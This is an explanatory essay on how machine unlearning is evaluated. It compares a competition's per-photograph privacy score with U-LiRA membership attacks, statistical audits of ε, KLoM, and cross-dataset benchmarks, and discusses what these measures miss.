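The competition's version of the test requires 512 retrained models to measure how well an approximate unlearning method works, whereas a company that receives a deletion request could get a perfect result by retraining its model once. In the talk *Are we making progress in machine unlearning?*, Triantafillou (2024) asked whether approximate unlearning really takes less compute than retraining if it needs frequent, compute-heavy evaluation. The organisers concede in their report that such an evaluation "defeats the purpose" of approximate unlearning.

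A company could test an algorithm once and then use it for many requests. If each unlearning run takes 20 per cent as long as retraining, each request saves 80 per cent of a retraining. The competition's test requires 512 retrainings, plus 512 unlearning runs that take as long as about 102 more. The company would make up the time spent on the test after 768 requests. With the Full version, it would need more than 56,000. These figures are again not the organisers', and they assume that the company handles each request separately.

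They also assume that one test is enough. The organisers argued that a company could rely on an earlier result only with strong evidence that performance doesn't change unexpectedly on new forget sets or datasets. Gathering that evidence also takes a lot of computation. Changing the forget set changes the retain set too, so an evaluator can reuse the original models but has to retrain a new group on the new retain set. Testing ten forget sets with 512 retrained models each would take 5,120 retrainings.

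The evidence is mixed. Several entries did well on three different divisions of CASIA-SURF, used for the public leaderboard, the final ranking and the 2024 analysis. That is encouraging, but the organisers chose all three forget sets in much the same way from the same collection, and real requests might come from a less typical group of people.

Triantafillou's talk also described research in which unlearning algorithms behaved differently depending on how far the model had memorised the forget set. Here, a model has memorised an example's label if it needs to train on that example to predict the label correctly. Dividing the forget set by degree of memorisation and unlearning the parts one after another gave better results than unlearning everything at once, and choosing a different algorithm for each part helped further. The researchers measured success by accuracy, so it's unclear whether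 F would improve too. But if algorithms respond differently to memorised examples, a good result on typical faces may not carry over to requests from people with unusual faces.

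## 2024 to 2026: does a high score show that data was forgotten?

The competition's test needs hundreds of retrained models because it estimates ε separately for each photograph. A pooled attack, which applies one rule to every photograph, needs far less computation, and most papers on unlearning used one. In March 2024, three months before the organisers published their analysis, a group at Google DeepMind that included Triantafillou measured how much pooled attacks miss.

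### One attacker per example

In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. They used each unlearning algorithm to make every classifier unlearn 40 different sets of 200 images, which gave 10,240 unlearned models per algorithm. They used half of these models to build attacks and the other half as targets.

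Their pooled attack learns a single rule to distinguish a model's outputs on forgotten images from its outputs on images it has never seen. Their per-example attack, U-LiRA, adapts LiRA to unlearning. For each image, it compares the target model's logit-scaled confidence with that of 128 models that trained on the image and then unlearned it, and 128 models that never trained on it.

Before unlearning, the pooled attack and U-LiRA were both right more than 78 per cent of the time. After unlearning with either of the two best algorithms, U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times that of the pooled attack. The pooled attack's accuracy fell below 55 per cent, which on its own looks like near-complete forgetting. It did worse than U-LiRA even though it could learn from the model it was attacking.

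This supports the organisers' decision to test each photograph separately. But the two attacks ranked the algorithms in a similar order, so a pooled attack may be enough to choose between methods. The organisers' simple attack had ranked the competition entries differently from F, but it used 500 unlearned models instead of 5,120 targets.

Even a per-example attack measures an algorithm's average behavior over many runs, but a company releases one model. For one image, U-LiRA gave an average probability above 0.9 that the image had been in the training data, yet it was wrong about ten of the 100 models that had unlearned the image. Those models differed only in the order of their training data, so how well a person is protected depends partly on chance.

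Unlearning too much can also expose the people whose data was removed. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google language model, on 1,000 ordinary prompts and responses plus 300 of their own, including random strings and made-up personal details. When they unlearned the random strings by training on the other data, the U-LiRA attack was least successful after two passes over that data. It then became more successful again, because the model had become worse at predicting the strings than a model that had never seen them. The competition's score also penalises unlearning too much.

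### People who did not ask to be forgotten

F covers only the forget set. Hayes and colleagues also ran U-LiRA on images in the retain set, before and after unlearning. Four of the algorithms made the attack more successful on a large share of these images. The share was nearly 70 per cent for the worst, NegGrad+, which trains the model to raise the error on the forget set and lower it on the retain set.

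Extra training on the retain set probably causes this, because the model fits those images more closely. Most of the leading competition entries ended with such a repair phase. The accuracy adjustment doesn't discourage this training and may even encourage it, because an algorithm that overfits the retain set can have higher retain accuracy than the retrained models. When Kleiman and colleagues ran the winning algorithm on CIFAR-100, its final score (0.0107) was higher than its F (0.0098), so the product of the two accuracy ratios was more than 1.

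In the score's defence, Hayes and colleagues compared unlearned models with the original ones, while the competition's standard would count only a difference from retrained models. Retraining may also make some of the remaining people easier to identify. But an evaluator could check whether unlearned and retrained models differ in this way with little extra computation, by running the same 1,024 models on some of the retain photographs and calculating ε̂ for those too.

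### An estimate from simple attacks

A high F means that attacks using one number and one or two thresholds mostly failed. Suppose unlearning rounded every confidence to four decimal places. Any pair of thresholds would enclose similar shares of unlearned and retrained models, so ε̂ would be low, but an attacker who looked at the fifth decimal place could separate the two groups almost perfectly.

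Real differences are unlikely to be that strange, but the choice of attack matters in practice. Hayes and colleagues built an example in which the unlearned models' confidences had two peaks but the same mean and spread as the retrained models' single peak. U-LiRA, which assumes that confidences follow a bell curve, was right about 58 per cent of the time, compared with nearly 80 per cent for a version without that assumption.

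Kleiman and colleagues tested whether simple attacks on the competition's winning algorithm could tell forget images from test images in CIFAR-10. Five attacks that each used one kind of information, such as the loss, were right about half the time. A random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) using all the information was right 96 per cent of the time, but a simpler classifier with the same information did no better than guessing. Without results from the same attack on retrained models, it is unclear how much of the 96 per cent comes from traces of training and how much from differences between the two sets of images.

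The best defence of the challenge's score is that the organisers only needed it to rank algorithms. To test whether an algorithm meets a stated ε, an auditor needs a lower bound on ε with a known confidence level. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) provides one.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues set aside 4,500 images from CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. In each run, they trained a model on the retain set and a random half of the 4,500, then unlearned that half. The auditor looked only at the unlearned model and guessed whether each of the 3,000 images it was most confident about had been in the training data. With perfect unlearning, about half of these guesses would be right. They used the number of correct guesses over ten runs to calculate a value that ε must exceed, with 95 per cent confidence and δ set to zero.

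Fine-tuning on the retain set, the competition's baseline, had an ε of at least 81.5 when the forget set was chosen at random and at least 84 when it came from different classes than the retain set. Raising the error on the forget set and then fine-tuning had lower bounds of 79.5 and 86 for the same two kinds of forget set. The highest bound, 142.5, came from a method that its inventors had proved to be private for convex problems, but training a neural network is not a convex problem.

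### Why 81.5 is not off the competition's scale

The competition's bins end at 6.5, but the audit measures how much a model reveals about thousands of images together. If every unlearned model is within ε of retraining, two unlearned models with different forget sets are within 2ε of each other. A given number of correct guesses is then at most e^(2ε) times as likely as it would be by chance.

A bound of 81.5 means that the auditor got about 66 per cent of its 3,000 guesses right, by a calculation that is not in the paper. The probability of doing so well by chance is about e^(−163), so 2ε must be at least 163. For a single photograph, an attack that is right 66 per cent of the time, with equal error rates, gives an ε̂ of only log(0.66/0.34), or about 0.7. The bound is much larger because it combines small leaks about thousands of people. If every photograph were equally exposed and no attack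 did better than 66 per cent, the same algorithm would score half a point per photograph in the competition.

The auditor also knew the model's starting weights and the order of its training data. In the competition, both varied between retrained models, which made differences harder to detect.

Certified unlearning comes with a mathematical proof that ε and δ stay below stated values. Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited two certified methods, model clipping and rewind-to-delete. Model clipping repeatedly shrinks the weights and adds noise before training on the retain set. Rewind-to-delete goes back to an earlier version of the model, trains it on the retain set and then adds noise. The bounds were small for both methods and about zero for model clipping.

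That is consistent with the proofs but doesn't show that the methods forget. The audit of model clipping also gave about zero when the certificate allowed an ε of 100,000, which is no protection. Either the method forgets far better than its proof guarantees, or the attack was too weak to find what remained.

The test used on the certified methods was also less sensitive. The auditor made a guess for each of six batches of 750 images, instead of for each of 4,500 single images, and even perfect guesses in ten runs could not have shown an ε above about 4. The model used for rewind-to-delete was only about 4 per cent accurate before unlearning, so there was little to remove.

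A low bound can also come from ruining the model's accuracy. When Sarmasarkar and colleagues increased the noise tenfold in the method with the bound of 142.5, the bound fell to 0.2, but test accuracy also fell, from 51 to 19 per cent. The competition's accuracy adjustment guards against this.

An audit came closer to the certificate in a much simpler setting, linear regression with noise added to the finished model. It found an ε of at least 2.5, where the certified limit was 10. The audit of neural networks and the competition both found that fine-tuning forgets poorly. But that audit didn't include the competition's leading entries, so these results don't show whether a high F goes with a low bound.

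### Is a retrained model the right target?

Even a perfect measurement of the distance to retraining would be of limited use if retraining were the wrong standard. Hayes and colleagues cite Thudi, Jia, Shumailov and Papernot (2022), who argued that guarantees of unlearning should concern the algorithm and not the finished model, partly because of forgeability. Each training step moves the weights according to an average over a small batch of examples, and a batch without a certain person's photograph may give almost the same average. Someone could therefore write down a sequence of batches that leads to nearly the same weights without using that photograph, so the weights alone can't prove whether the model trained on it.

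This is a serious problem for a person when a company assures them that it has deleted their data. It is less of a problem for the competition, because the organisers ran the entrants' programs themselves and compared the results of two known procedures. A good score is evidence about the program, but it can't show that a company ran it.

Requiring a match with a retrained model may also be stricter than necessary. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Attribute-to-Delete* that any useful model would be acceptable if its distribution doesn't depend on the forget set. A company could train a different kind of network on the retain set, or average several networks trained on it. No forgotten photograph would have influenced the resulting model, but it could score badly because its confidences differ from those of the retrained models.

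The drawback of a freer standard is that someone has to choose the reference. If entrants had chosen their own, the organisers would have had to check that each one was useful and independent of the forget set, and scores would not have been comparable. A fixed reference was a sensible choice for a contest, even though some methods that do forget could score lower because of it.

For some uses of unlearning, matching a retrained model isn't a strict enough test. Georgiev and colleagues list removing poisoned data as one such application. Suppose an attacker has planted 1,000 images that make a classifier misread a certain sticker, and the company finds only 300 of them. A model retrained without those 300 would still learn to misread the sticker from the other 700. An unlearning algorithm that matched this retrained model exactly would get a perfect score, but the company's model would still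 be compromised. The company needs to test whether the model still misreads the sticker. The competition, however, was about people withdrawing their photographs, and for that purpose it makes sense to compare against a model trained without them.

### Do the winning methods work elsewhere?

The organisers had already found that the winning entry did badly when they reused it on handwritten characters. *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) reported a broader test of 18 methods, seven of them from the competition. The researchers used five image datasets and two types of network, ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, and repeated each evaluation from ten different starting points. They tried 300 combinations of settings when tuning a method, so a method was less likely to fail only because its settings were wrong.

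The competition's best method was less reliable on other datasets and networks. Two other entries, Masked-Small-Gradients and Convolution-Transpose, did consistently well, including against U-LiRA. Cadet and colleagues also found fine-tuning with well-tuned hyperparameters consistent enough to recommend as a baseline, although it did poorly in the competition and in the 2026 audit. A method can perform consistently across datasets and still leave traces of the data that a stronger attack can find.

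The audit's results also varied widely between tasks. On CIFAR-100, raising the error on the forget set gave almost the same bound as plain fine-tuning. On a model trained to predict the text of Shakespeare's plays, the bounds were 0.17 and 16, respectively.

The evidence undermines the use of one high score as proof that an algorithm works in general. Not all of this is a fault in the score, since a measurement can be correct for one collection of faces without predicting results on handwriting. The contest also identified at least two methods that performed well elsewhere, although neither was its top entry.

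### Other ways to measure

Georgiev and colleagues proposed a replacement called KLoM, short for "KL divergence of margins". A margin is a number that describes how strongly a model favours the correct label. For each example x, KLoM compares the distribution of margins P in the reference models with the distribution Q in the unlearned models:

KLoM(x) = average over P of log(P(margin) / Q(margin))

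A value of zero means the two distributions are the same. The reference models are usually retrained, but an evaluator may choose others. Georgiev and colleagues calculate KLoM for forget, retain and validation examples, and report both the average and the 95th percentile for each group. Measuring the retain examples would reveal some of the harm to the retain set that F leaves out, and reporting the 95th percentile would make it harder to overlook a few badly protected people.

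KLoM also penalizes an algorithm that turns the model into a random guesser, as the competition's score would. U-LiRA would give such an algorithm a good score, because a random guesser treats forgotten and unseen images alike.

However, KLoM averages over the reference models, while ε̂ depends on the most revealing threshold. Suppose unlearning works perfectly in 98 per cent of runs, but in the other 2 per cent leaves the model far more confident about a photograph than any retrained model would be. KLoM is then log(1/0.98), or about 0.02, which looks excellent. About ten of 512 unlearned models would fail in this way. If a threshold has those ten and one retrained model above it, ε̂ is about log 10, or 2.3 (with δ close to zero), and the photograph earns only 0.06 points. Someone worried about rare failures would prefer ε̂ here.

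| Measure | Compares unlearned models with | Examples tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition score | Retrained models | Forget set, one at a time | Points for the strongest simple attack, adjusted for accuracy |
| U-LiRA, from Hayes and colleagues | Models that never saw the example | Mainly the forget set, one at a time | How often the attack is right |
| KLoM, from Georgiev and colleagues | Any suitable reference models | Forget, retain and validation sets, one at a time | Average difference between distributions |
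| Audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues | Unlearned models with other forget sets | Many forget examples jointly | Lower bound on ε, with 95 per cent confidence |

Like the competition's score, U-LiRA, KLoM and the audit of neural networks test only a model's outputs. This weakness matters more as algorithms get better at imitating the right outputs. Georgiev and colleagues' own method predicts what a retrained model would output for selected examples and trains the original model to copy those predictions. It did better than earlier methods on KLoM, and the model also imitated a retrained model's outputs on examples not used in that training.

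### What happens when an algorithm skips part of the forget set?

In 2025, Kleiman and colleagues unintentionally tested the competition's score while trying to save time by not unlearning examples that had barely affected the model. They estimated each training image's influence, meaning how much the model's predictions would change without that image. They then removed the least influential images from the forget set and ran the competition's winning algorithm on the rest.

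With the complete CIFAR-10 forget set, F was 0.0191. It was 0.0197 when the least influential 20 per cent of the images were left out, and 0.0213 when 60 per cent were left out. These differences are within the margins of error, so the competition's measure showed no discernible harm even when the algorithm was not applied to more than half of the images it was meant to forget.

Kleiman and colleagues conclude that those images didn't need unlearning, and they have some direct evidence. Models retrained without the least influential 60 per cent still classified 97.7 per cent of the removed images correctly, compared with 91.2 per cent for images removed at random. A model may have little to forget about an image if it learns almost the same thing without it.

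But correct classification is a weak test of whether an image still affects a model. A model might give the right label a probability of 0.8 if it wasn't trained on the image and 0.99 if it was, and an attacker could use that difference to infer whether the image was in the training data.

The other reading is that the score was too insensitive to show the difference. Kleiman and colleagues used 20 models of each kind instead of 512, and F was already close to zero when the algorithm unlearned everything. If most images were adding almost nothing to the score, skipping them could hardly lower it.

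Two more runs would help decide between these readings. One would skip the *most* influential images, and the other would calculate F for the original model without any unlearning. If F stayed at about 0.02 in both, the score could not distinguish forgetting from doing nothing in this setting. If it fell clearly, the case for skipping the least influential images would be much stronger.
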